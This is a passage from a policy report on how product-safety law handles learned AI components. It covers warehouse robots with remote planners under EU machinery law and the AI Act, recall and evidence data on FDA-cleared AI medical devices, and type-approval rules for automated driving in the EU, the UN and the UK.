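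An advance plan solves this problem if the maker foresaw that kind of fix, but not if the fix is a different camera. In that case the maker can still bar robots from the cold store the same day, which reduces productivity somewhat but needs no new network. The objection also depends on the fix working. Retraining can cause new errors, and a maker in a hurry is likely to test the new network on people in hooded coats but not on people on ladders. The objection is therefore a convincing reason not to require a full outside assessment of every update, but it doesn't justify releasing an update without testing it against limits set beforehand.

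In Europe, manufacturers would also benefit from knowing which updates count as routine. CERRE suggests that the Commission publish examples of updates that do and updates that don't, as EU medical device authorities have done for software changes. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification under the AI Act.

### When the planner's supplier replaces the model

Suppose the frontier developer replaces the model behind the planner, and the new version finds shorter routes through the packing aisles, so each robot meets 30 people an hour instead of 10. If the detector misses one person in 10 million, dangerous failures rise from one to three per million hours. The robot then no longer meets performance level d, even though the detector works as well as it did when the maker tested it.

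CERRE describes the same effect in a hospital. One AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The alarm system may then get worse, because its provider validated it with the old scores. The recalibration probably isn't a substantial modification on its own, and nobody has changed the alarm system.

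The law gives an awkward result whether or not replacing the robot's remote model counts as a substantial modification of the robot. If it does, whoever replaced the model becomes the robot's manufacturer. On a literal reading, that is the frontier developer, which may not know that the robot exists. A court would probably avoid this result by finding that the robot's maker foresaw the change when it chose a service that the supplier regularly updates. A foreseen change is not a substantial modification, so nobody would have to do a new assessment. Instead, the maker should have covered the update in its original risk assessment, before the new model existed.

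The maker can do that only by making the robot safe whatever the planner outputs. It could use written rules to cap the robot's speed and the number of trips through busy aisles, and base the risk assessment on those caps. The new model could still make the robot less efficient, but it couldn't triple the number of encounters.

The maker also has to notice the change. Once the high-risk rules apply, the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and authorities will be able to fine either of them for failing to. That duty does not extend to machinery, so the robot's maker depends on whatever notice its contract promises. The robot's own records may not help either, because machinery law requires a machine to identify the safety-relevant software "installed on it", and the planner's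 model is installed on someone else's servers. A careful maker would record the model version with every route and send the planner the same few hundred test instructions each night to detect unannounced changes.

The maker also has to do the retesting. The supplier doesn't know the robot's braking distance or the aisle layout, and the warehouse operator knows the aisles but has no test hall or access to the model.

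Fixing the model version is worthwhile because the robot keeps using the model that the maker tested while the maker tests the next one. But the supplier can retire the old version long before the robot wears out, and it can also change the system around the model. CERRE lists revised system prompts (standing instructions to a model) and reconfigured input or output filters among the changes that can alter a system's risk. If the supplier tightens a filter, for example, a planner could start rejecting some instructions even though its model is fixed.

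A local copy removes the supplier's control over all of this. The maker needs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, or a licence to hold the parameters itself. It must also secure the model and fix its faults, and it may be left with an ageing planner that nobody else maintains. Neither a fixed version nor a local copy addresses changes in the warehouse.

### Noticing when performance falls

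A site with 20 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year and meeting ten people an hour, has 800,000 encounters a year. If the detector misses one person in 10 million, the site will have a miss about every 12 years. If new lighting makes the detector ten times worse, it will have one every 15 months. Counting misses would not reveal the decline for several years, and most misses leave no trace because the network recorded only an empty aisle. The maker could count misses across its whole fleet, but robots in other buildings still have the old lighting, so their results would hide the problem.

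Manufacturers therefore need indirect signs, such as how often the laser scanner detects an obstacle where the network detects none, and they need to choose these signs early. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) recommends that, before approval, manufacturers describe their performance measures and the groups for which they will check them.

Machinery law currently requires little monitoring after sale. Manufacturers must test samples of machines already on the market when they consider it appropriate, and keep a register of complaints if necessary. The European Union's AI Act goes further. Its *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. The Commission must publish guidance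 with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027 and reflect the monitoring duty in the machinery requirements due in 2028. In the United States, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices also covers plans for detecting drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*.

Article 73 of the AI Act adds a duty to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious injury, to the authorities. A gradual loss of accuracy that has not yet hurt anyone would not normally count. Similarly, *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture slow degradation, because such degradation isn't a reportable event.

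If a machinery manufacturer has reason to believe that a machine fails to comply and presents a risk, it must already tell the authorities immediately in every member state where it supplied the machine, even if nobody has been injured. This duty would cover a detector that had become unreliable, but only once the manufacturer knew. The packers and their managers are more likely than the manufacturer to see a near miss, and the Machinery Regulation doesn't require them to report it to anyone.

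When a fault is found, the maker can often correct it by sending every robot the previous software version. If that isn't enough, a withdrawal keeps unsold robots from reaching customers, and a recall brings back those already in use. An authority could order either, or make the maker disconnect the planner. But the Machinery Regulation gives the authority no clear power to make the frontier developer restore the old model.

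### What market surveillance authorities can inspect

National authorities can demand a machine's source code if they need it to check compliance, but the European Parliament and Council define source code as software written in a programming language so that humans can understand it. A trained network's parameters are millions of numbers that no one can read that way. Authorities can also demand all the documentation they need to establish conformity. This should cover the test reports and might cover the network, though a manufacturer could dispute that. Article 74 of the AI Act also lets authorities demand training and test data, but the Commission does not have to carry this provision over into machinery law either.

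The remote planner is even harder to inspect, because by the time an inspector investigates an accident, the supplier may have retired the version that chose the route. The duty to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year may not help, since it covers only machines with self-evolving behaviour, and the planner may not count as part of the safety system.

There appear to be no public figures on how many machine-learning specialists the authorities employ, but the European Commission has acknowledged that the authorities lack resources. When their cooperation group on machinery reported to the Commission in April, the topics in the minutes were a product standard, e-scooters and e-bikes. This is weak evidence that AI is a low priority, because the minutes may not list everything.

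The Commission's AI Office has stronger powers. Since August it has been able to inspect companies' premises, appoint outside experts, and order companies to explain their AI systems and give access to them. The Office has exclusive supervision of systems built on a provider's own model, but the European Union's legislators excluded AI in products covered by the Act's list of product laws. Even if a frontier developer built the whole robot itself, a national machinery authority would inspect it.

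### Designs already on the market

The grace period in Article 111(2) of the AI Act lets a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit before 2 August 2028 keep selling the same type and model without additional certification under the Act. A toy company could sell its first ride-on car with learned braking in July 2028 and then sell identical cars for years, although toy law would still apply to them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

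The exemption for older products spares manufacturers from having to recertify them in the middle of a production run. But it has no end date for private buyers, and it ends only if the manufacturer makes a significant change to the design. According to the recitals of the original Act, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Changes planned in the first conformity assessment would therefore not count, but an older product never had an assessment under the Act in which to plan them.

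A company that finds a fault in its braking network therefore has a reason to hesitate before retraining it, because the retrained version could end the exemption for every car it sells afterwards. The Commission could remove that reason by stating in its guidelines that a tested safety fix does not count as a significant change.

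## What the record of AI medical devices shows

Regulators have been approving learned components in medical devices for three decades, so these devices provide the most evidence on how well product approval works for such components. The US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI devices goes back to 1995 and had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. About three quarters are for radiology, for instance programs that mark suspicious spots on a scan.

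Almost all of these devices reached the market through comparison with an earlier device, and many had no published clinical study. Manufacturers have recalled only about one in 20 of the devices, but recalls are a poor measure of how often a device gives the wrong answer. Most of the research is American, partly because Europe has no dedicated public list of AI devices, as Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

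### Three routes in the United States

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* counted how many AI devices had taken each route to market by June 2024:

| Route | Used for | What the manufacturer has to show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Devices like one already legally on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device | 924 |
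| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | That the device is safe and effective in its own right | 22 |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | The same, normally with clinical trials | 4 |

The share cleared by comparison has hardly changed since. By the end of 2025 it was 1,376 of 1,430 devices (96%), according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 84 of 86 AI devices (98%), according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

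To get a 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer compares its device with an earlier one, called the predicate, that has the same intended use. If the new device uses different technology, the manufacturer must show that the difference raises no new kinds of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Manufacturers have a good reason to prefer this route to a De Novo request, which doesn't rely on a predicate, because the review is typically shorter. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that in 2024 the median review took 151 days for a 510(k) clearance and 372 days for a De Novo request.

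A De Novo decision creates a new category of device with its own requirements, and later manufacturers can use the comparison route. Some categories have a numerical threshold. According to *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*, software that moves scans with suspected lesions to the top of a radiologist's list needs an area under the curve above 0.95. This means it gives a randomly chosen scan with a lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without one more than 95% of the time. Many categories have no such minimum, but this example shows that a regulator can set one for a narrow task, which the EU has not yet done for person detectors.

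### The European route

EU law sorts medical devices into four main risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers assess most class I devices themselves, but a notified body must be involved from class IIa upwards. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and class III if a wrong decision could kill someone. For a class IIa device, the notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines the technical documentation for a sample of its products. The checks are stricter for classes IIb and III.

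*The lucent yet opaque challenge* gives class IIa as the typical European class for radiology AI, and counts about 40 notified bodies in place of a single agency. It also notes that Europe has no comparison route. Every manufacturer has to write a clinical evaluation of its own device, though it may use data from an equivalent device as evidence. That sounds stricter than the American system, but without a public list of devices and their recalls, it is hard to check whether it works better.

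### How far a chain of comparisons can stretch

*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains that comparing a new device with an earlier one can support the conclusion that the new one introduces no new hazards and works at least as well. If nobody has shown that the earlier device helps patients, the comparison can't show that the new one does. The earlier device was often itself compared with an even older one, and after several rounds the latest device may have little in common with the first.

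Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced these chains for 98 radiology programs. One of them runs as follows:

1. In 2018 the FDA authorised OsteoDetect, which looks for bone fractures, as a new kind of device.
2. The maker of Transpara, which looks for breast lesions on mammograms, got clearance by comparing it with OsteoDetect.
3. Other manufacturers compared their breast devices with Transpara, and the chain eventually reached a device for prostate cancer.

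A fracture and a tumour are both unusual patterns in an image, but a network that detects fractures needs different training images from one that detects tumours, and makes different mistakes. The problem is older than neural networks. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces a chain from a 1995 test for illicit drugs, through software for autoimmune disorders, to a 2008 test that identifies where a tumour originated.

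Most of the chains that Youssef and colleagues traced were less strange. They found changes of function only among the 25 programs that help with diagnosis, not among the 67 that sort urgent scans or the six that only detect abnormalities. The FDA can also demand test results for the new product, so the chain doesn't mean that it accepted evidence about bones as evidence about breasts. The public can check very little of this. None of the 98 programs' makers had published the instructions they gave to the people who labelled the images, and the makers of 56 programs did not explain how they had determined the correct answers.

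*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) reports that for more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021, the chain of predicate devices began with one that had no learned component. A neural network compared with a conventional program could match it on average and still fail in a new way, for example on patients who were rare in the network's training data.

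### How much clinical evidence the devices had

Windecker and colleagues read the FDA's public documents for 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024. For 505 of them (56%), the documents reported a clinical performance study. For 218 (24%), the documents stated that no such study had been done, and for the other 180 they didn't mention whether one had.

The studies were often weak or badly described. Of the 505, 193 were retrospective, meaning researchers ran the device on old cases. Another 41 were prospective, with new patients, and 12 were randomised trials. The documents gave no design for the remaining 259. Only 145 included results by sex, and 117 included results by age.

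A retrospective test can show whether a network finds tumours in stored scans, but not whether a busy radiologist will notice the network's warning or stop looking carefully when there is none. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* found that only 56 of 717 radiology devices (8%) had been tested with a human in the loop.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* used the much stricter criterion of whether anyone had tested if patients did better. The researchers searched a trial register and a database of medical papers and could link only 2.5% of devices to a registered prospective trial, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026). The criterion is too strict for some products. A program that measures the volume of a heart chamber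 can be useful if it measures accurately, and a trial of survival rates would be an expensive way to check that. Some manufacturers may also have unpublished evidence. But three devices out of 1,357 is very few, and many of the rest do influence treatment.

### Recalls

In the United States, a recall can be a correction as well as a removal, so a software fix may count as one. Three groups of researchers have recently published figures:

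- Windecker and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices (4.8%), after a median of 1.2 years.
- Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found recalls of 60 devices (6.3%). Many of these had several, which made 182 recall events in all.
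- Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, examined the causes of 162 recalls among 878 devices.

Lee and colleagues report that 43% of recall events came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. This figure may be partly inflated, because the FDA authorised many of the devices too recently for a late recall to have happened. But the researchers also made an estimate that accounts for short follow-up, in which manufacturers recalled 3.4% of devices in the first year and another 3.1% over the next two years combined. The annual risk therefore roughly halves after the first year, which suggests that some faults could have been found before sale.

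Lee and colleagues attributed 109 of the 182 events to diagnostic or measurement errors, and 44 to delays or loss of function. Chen and colleagues found that software design caused 42% of AI device recalls, compared with 7% for all 510(k) devices and 32% for other devices that depend on software, which are the fairer comparison. Neither set of categories separates a network that misreads a scan from an ordinary bug in the program that displays the result. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* concluded in 2023 that only a few recalls might have involved the learned part of the device.

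### Whether missing evidence leads to recalls

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, returned to the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had studied. The last column of this table is their estimate for a typical radiology device with no reported problems:

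| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated recall risk in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% |

The raw figures show a threefold difference in recalls between devices with and without a study. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, the risk of recall at any given time was only 1.39 times as high for devices with no information as for those with a study. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no real difference.

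Hardware probably explains much of the change. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with a physical machine, but 2.1% of software-only devices. A machine can fail because of a cable or battery, however good its AI is. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, but not for hardware, so their figure of 2.8 may be too high.

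The adjusted figures could also be too low. Ren and colleagues used a statistical method that pulls weak effects towards zero, to avoid being misled by chance in a small number of recalls. They also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers reported after sale. If poor validation causes those problems, and the problems cause recalls, the adjustment hides part of the effect of poor validation. Both groups started from the FDA's list, so their results are not independent.

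Recalls also depend on how much people use a device. Suppose two networks each make a serious, obvious error once in 10,000 scans. Hospitals run a million scans through the first, which makes about 100 errors, and its manufacturer recalls it. They run 2,000 through the second, which has an 82% chance of making no such error. The second looks safer only because hospitals use it less. This may help explain why listed companies made 53% of the devices in the study by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 92% of recalls. The researchers suggest that investors push these companies to launch too early, but the companies may just sell more and be better at reporting faults.

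The most worrying errors may never lead to a recall. If a network misses a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, nobody knows at the time that the device failed. A low recall rate is therefore weak evidence that AI devices are accurate, and the link between recalls and missing clinical studies is weak evidence that more studies would prevent recalls. There is still a case for clinical studies, because a regulator should want to know whether a device works on the patients who will depend on it, even if it is never recalled. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. This would allow early sales while still requiring the evidence later.

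### Generative models in devices

A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive, a trade news site, that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device by September 2026. UpDoc, a product that helps adults manage their insulin, makes this less clear. The FDA cleared it in December 2025, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that the company describes UpDoc as the first medical software with large language models that talk to patients.

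IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* describes a product with two separate services. One talks with the patient to collect blood sugar readings, meals and symptoms, and the other carries out dosing instructions that a physician has defined. Both statements could be true if the FDA doesn't call a device generative when the language model handles only the conversation. The design resembles a warehouse robot whose planner can't override a fixed speed limit. It has a similar weakness, because the language model could misinterpret a blood sugar reading and pass the wrong number to a correct dosing rule.

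Some patients can use generative devices before any authorisation. In a pilot programme called TEMPO, the FDA lets companies collect real-world data without the usual pre-sale review. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent. The FDA has also given several generative tools a "breakthrough" designation, which gives a company closer contact with reviewers but does not authorise the product. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces this designation for software that drafts radiology reports.

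In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is not guidance, and the FDA left open whether it already has the legal power to do everything the paper describes. The starting point is that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for ordinary sample testing. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describe an alternative modelled loosely on how doctors qualify:

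1. **Risk.** The FDA would consider how much the device does, from giving information to acting alone, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.
2. **Benchmarks.** The manufacturer would test the device's clinical knowledge and safety behaviour on a fixed, reusable set of tasks.
3. **Clinical confirmation.** It would then try the device in more realistic conditions. In a shadow deployment, for example, the device answers real cases but nobody acts on its answers.
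4. **Monitoring.** After sale, the manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks and have clinicians review samples of the output.

Exams are a weaker test of language models than of doctors. They work for doctors partly because someone who can answer the hard questions can usually answer the easy ones, which is less safe to assume about a language model. Clinical confirmation is therefore the more important test. Lenz points out that the FDA doesn't discuss how a manufacturer should specify what a device with such varied output is supposed to do. Without a specification, it is hard to set a pass mark for either test.

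The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The recall record is a reason for caution, because monitoring works only for errors that somebody notices. A clinician who reviews a sample of a chatbot's answers will notice bad advice but will find it much harder to notice that the chatbot failed to ask about chest pain when it should have.

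Under the FDA's approach, the manufacturer would have to test the finished device, not just the general-purpose model it uses. The FDA proposes voluntary master files for devices built on another company's model. The model's developer would send the agency confidential information about the model, and device makers could refer to it with the developer's permission. Makers of drug capsules already use a similar arrangement, which lets drug companies use a capsule without learning its recipe. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product is safe.

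Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that healthcare providers want technology companies, not doctors, to be responsible for these devices. The providers argue that the makers of these tools are best able to evaluate them. That is a reasonable argument for holding the manufacturer responsible rather than the doctor, but it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the device maker and the company that trained the model. The FDA received hundreds of comments on its discussion paper on these devices, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that a formal policy could take months or years.

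European law has no separate route for generative devices. The manufacturer states an intended purpose, which determines the risk class, and writes a clinical evaluation for that purpose. In June 2025, the EU's device authorities and AI Board issued joint guidance on how device law fits with the AI Act. They confirmed that AI in a device is high-risk under the Act only if a notified body has to assess the device.

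### Software that stays outside device law

US device law excludes software for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle but is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. EU device law likewise excludes well-being software and general-purpose software, even if a hospital uses it. In both systems, whether software counts as a device depends heavily on the manufacturer's stated purpose, much as a machine's instructions set the limits of its risk assessment.

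Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give users personal wellness recommendations. The company told MedTech Dive that it didn't need to submit the feature to the FDA. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told the same site that most generative tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" while their makers wait for clearer rules.

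The exclusion is sensible for a tool that fills in appointment forms, but harder to defend for general chatbots, which people consult about their health whatever the developer's stated purpose. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for mental health. Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions even if nobody markets them for health. Device law is badly suited to that, because regulators would need an intended medical use to assess. But the current rules are odd, because a company that tests its chatbot for use in depression and says so faces more regulation than one that says nothing about how people use its chatbot.

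### The European dispute over the AI Act

Medical devices are still in Section A of the AI Act's list of product laws. From August 2028, AI devices that need a notified body will have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as device law. In December 2025, as part of a wider reform of device law, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, which would end most of the Act's direct application to them. The July 2026 amendments moved only machinery to Section B. The proposal for devices still needs approval from Parliament and the Council.

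Device makers have a stronger case for the move than machinery makers had. Device law already requires a quality system, risk management, clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale, and most AI devices already need an outside assessor. A second set of requirements would add cost and could delay products that help patients. But Zanon Diaz and colleagues compared the two laws for AI that inspects devices in the factory and found that the AI Act's duties differ from those in device law in scope and depth, including on training data and on monitoring a model in use.

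Notified bodies have reasons both to support and to oppose moving devices to Section B. The move would spare them a second designation under the AI Act and the risk of a backlog in 2028. But it would also remove a check that assessors understand machine learning, so bodies that have already hired specialists would lose an advantage over those that haven't.

Patients could lose the most if the replacement rules are weak. The AI Act requires manufacturers to document accuracy for specific groups of people, and the American documents show that manufacturers rarely publish this information voluntarily. Patients also lose if a useful device arrives late or never, so more paperwork does not always help them.

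The European Union's July amendments already allow a compromise, because they let the Commission exempt Section A products from individual requirements. For medical devices, the Commission could, for example, drop the AI Act's separate duties on quality management and keep those on training data and accuracy for different groups. This would take longer than moving the whole sector at once, but the Commission would have to identify what device law already covers before removing anything.

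A change to the risk classes could matter as much as the choice of section. If the reform put some diagnostic software in class I, its makers would no longer need a notified body. The AI in it would then stop being high-risk, even if medical devices stayed in Section A.

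## Vehicles and aircraft: approving the organisation as well as the product

Medical device regulators mostly judge the product, and look at the company's quality system to support that judgement. Car and aircraft regulators sometimes go further by approving a product only once they are satisfied with the company that designs it, and by supervising both afterwards. Of existing systems, this comes closest to combining product approval with a licence for the company. It failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, killing 346 people.

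### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

In the EU, a carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a new model. A national authority, or a test organisation working for it, examines the design, tests sample vehicles and checks that the factory will build every car to match the approved design. In the US, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes those standards, tests some cars already on sale, and can order a recall of vehicles with a safety defect, even if they meet every standard.

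US law requires these standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains. A standard for braking distance can meet that requirement, but nobody has written an equally specific test of whether a computer drives well, and no federal regulation covers the subject. A US robotaxi company therefore certifies that its cars meet the standards for brakes and lights, but not that the software can drive. Some states fill part of the gap by requiring the company to hold a permit.

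An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, such as certain streets in dry weather. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain. With driver assistance, the driver has to keep watching the road and stays responsible. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance separately.

### The UN rules on automated driving

According to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), a UN forum adopted international rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. The rules consist of two closely related texts with different legal effects.

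Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that countries can write into their own law. Under the procedure described in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a signatory should start doing so or explain in writing why it cannot. Sidley says the United States "almost certainly will not" adopt it. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises documents on vehicle rules. China has published a mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs says will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

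UN Regulation 185, which is for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's certificates, is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027.

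A manufacturer that wants approval for a robotaxi will have to go through four stages:

1. **Audit of the company.** The manufacturer runs a safety management system, meaning a set of procedures and responsibilities for finding and controlling risks from development until the last car leaves service. Internal and independent auditors check it periodically.
2. **Safety case.** The manufacturer writes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain.
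3. **Tests.** It supports the argument with simulation, track tests and driving on public roads. The authority checks whether the simulator is realistic enough to trust and can ask for more tests.
4. **Reporting from the road.** After approval, the manufacturer monitors its cars, investigates safety problems and reports them to the authority. Each car must also record safety-relevant data.

The audit and the safety case depend on each other. If the safety case cites ten million simulated journeys, the authority can rerun a few hundred of them. For the rest, it has to rely on the company to record its failures honestly and give its testers enough independence to report bad results, both of which an auditor can examine. A good audit can't replace the tests, though, because a careful company can still build a car that brakes too late for cyclists.

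The UN's cybersecurity rules for vehicles already link the two approvals legally. An authority certifies the company's management system for up to three years, and the company needs that certificate to get its vehicle types approved. If it loses the certificate, it can lose the vehicle approvals too, which is a strong sanction. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, associations of carmakers and suppliers pointed out in September that nobody has settled how a successful challenge to one management-system certificate would affect the others issued for the same system.

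### Judging an argument instead of a test score

The new rules rely more on company audits, safety cases and monitoring than on pass marks, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The rules require the car to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, but they don't define that standard numerically. Under draft guidance, manufacturers should explain how they worked out what such a driver would do.

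There is good reason to leave out the number, because a fixed set of test scenarios would tell engineers exactly which situations to train for, and a car could pass them all and still fail at an unusual junction. But approval then depends on how well officials can judge a long technical argument, and on whether they all judge it alike. A country that recognises foreign certificates has to accept the judgement of even the most lenient authority. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK has already found requirements in Regulation 185 that lack instructions for assessing them. The motoring federation FIA supports the rules but, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls them a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

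The EU has had similar rules since 2022, and they are more exact about what the authority should look for. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, the manufacturer must show that its system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A car that is excellent on empty roads but poor around cyclists would fail the second comparison. The manufacturer can keep its most sensitive analysis on its own premises but must open it for inspection. The authority then makes spot checks, tests selected functions on a track and watches the car in real traffic.

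Approval means that the authority finds the remaining risk acceptable for the car to enter service. The manufacturer is still responsible for safety throughout the system's lifetime, so it cannot excuse a later accident by citing its certificate.

The EU also limits how many cars an undetected fault could affect. It exempts driverless vehicles from some ordinary vehicle rules only while registrations of each type stay at or below 1,500 a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift this limit with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. For these systems, the Commission did write specific tests. Testers must put the "smallest relevant object" behind a bend, on a ramp and in a parking space, and the car must stop for it each time.

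The rules define that object weakly, as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and let the manufacturer specify it. A system that cannot detect a crawling child could therefore pass with a larger dummy. An alert official could still insist on a dummy the size of a crawling child, because the car must also avoid all collisions with road users in its path and the authority sets the pass criteria. Putting the object's size in the rules would have been safer.

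### When a supplier provides the driving software

Many carmakers will buy their driving systems from another company, just as the warehouse robot's maker buys access to its planner. The Commission's 2026 amendment requires the carmaker to make arrangements with every organisation involved in developing the system, including suppliers, so that those organisations also meet the relevant safety management requirements. Machinery law has no equivalent duty. For valet parking, the carmaker remains solely responsible for compliance, whoever operates the system.

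The UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency have suggested approving a driving system as a separate technical unit under Regulation 185, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. An authority would audit the software company once, and each carmaker would show that the system works in its own car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they found that the requirements are hard to divide, that a supplier might withhold information, and that it is unclear who would be legally responsible. They therefore propose sharing the safety management requirements and still validating the system in the vehicle. Testing the unit alone would not be enough, because a driving system tuned for a low car with short braking distances can be dangerous in a loaded van.

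The drafters left further questions about learned components for later. Some companies now use a single neural network for the whole process from camera images to steering. Japan notes that such a network can respond flexibly and needs less detailed maps, but that investigators may be unable to reproduce an error or find its cause. It has proposed identifying the problems before considering special requirements. The Netherlands wants an audited AI management system covering data, training, testing and changes, partly to avoid re-approving each model update. The working group for this second phase first meets on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

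The Dutch proposal would speed up updates, but a well-run retraining procedure can still produce a worse network. The audit would therefore need to be combined with fixed limits for every new version, as in the FDA's advance change plans.

### Four kinds of permission in the United Kingdom

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* separates the vehicle, the company responsible for how it drives and the company that runs the service. Most of this system does not operate yet. When it does, a driverless taxi will need several permissions:

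| Permission | Who holds it | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type approval | Vehicle manufacturer | The vehicle's technical safety | Exists, but detailed rules for automated driving are in preparation |
| Authorisation | A named company, called the authorised self-driving entity | Whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and who answers for it | Expected in the second half of 2027 |
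| Operator licence | The company running journeys with nobody in charge on board | Supervision and day-to-day operation | Expected in the second half of 2027 |
| Passenger permit | The taxi or bus service | Carrying passengers, with local consent where required | Available since 15 May 2026 |

The authorised entity may be the carmaker or the software developer. It must be of good repute, have enough money to meet its obligations and be capable of keeping the vehicle safe. If the car runs red lights, the regulator can fine the entity, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A person in the driving seat is generally not liable for how the car drives itself. The operator has other duties, such as dealing with a car that has stopped across a tram line.

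Product law can leave several companies blaming each other for a failure. This division helps with that problem because the regulator knows in advance which company must answer for the driving and which for the recovery. Disputes can still arise when both companies contribute to a failure, for example if a software update makes the cars stop more often and the operator has too few staff to recover them.

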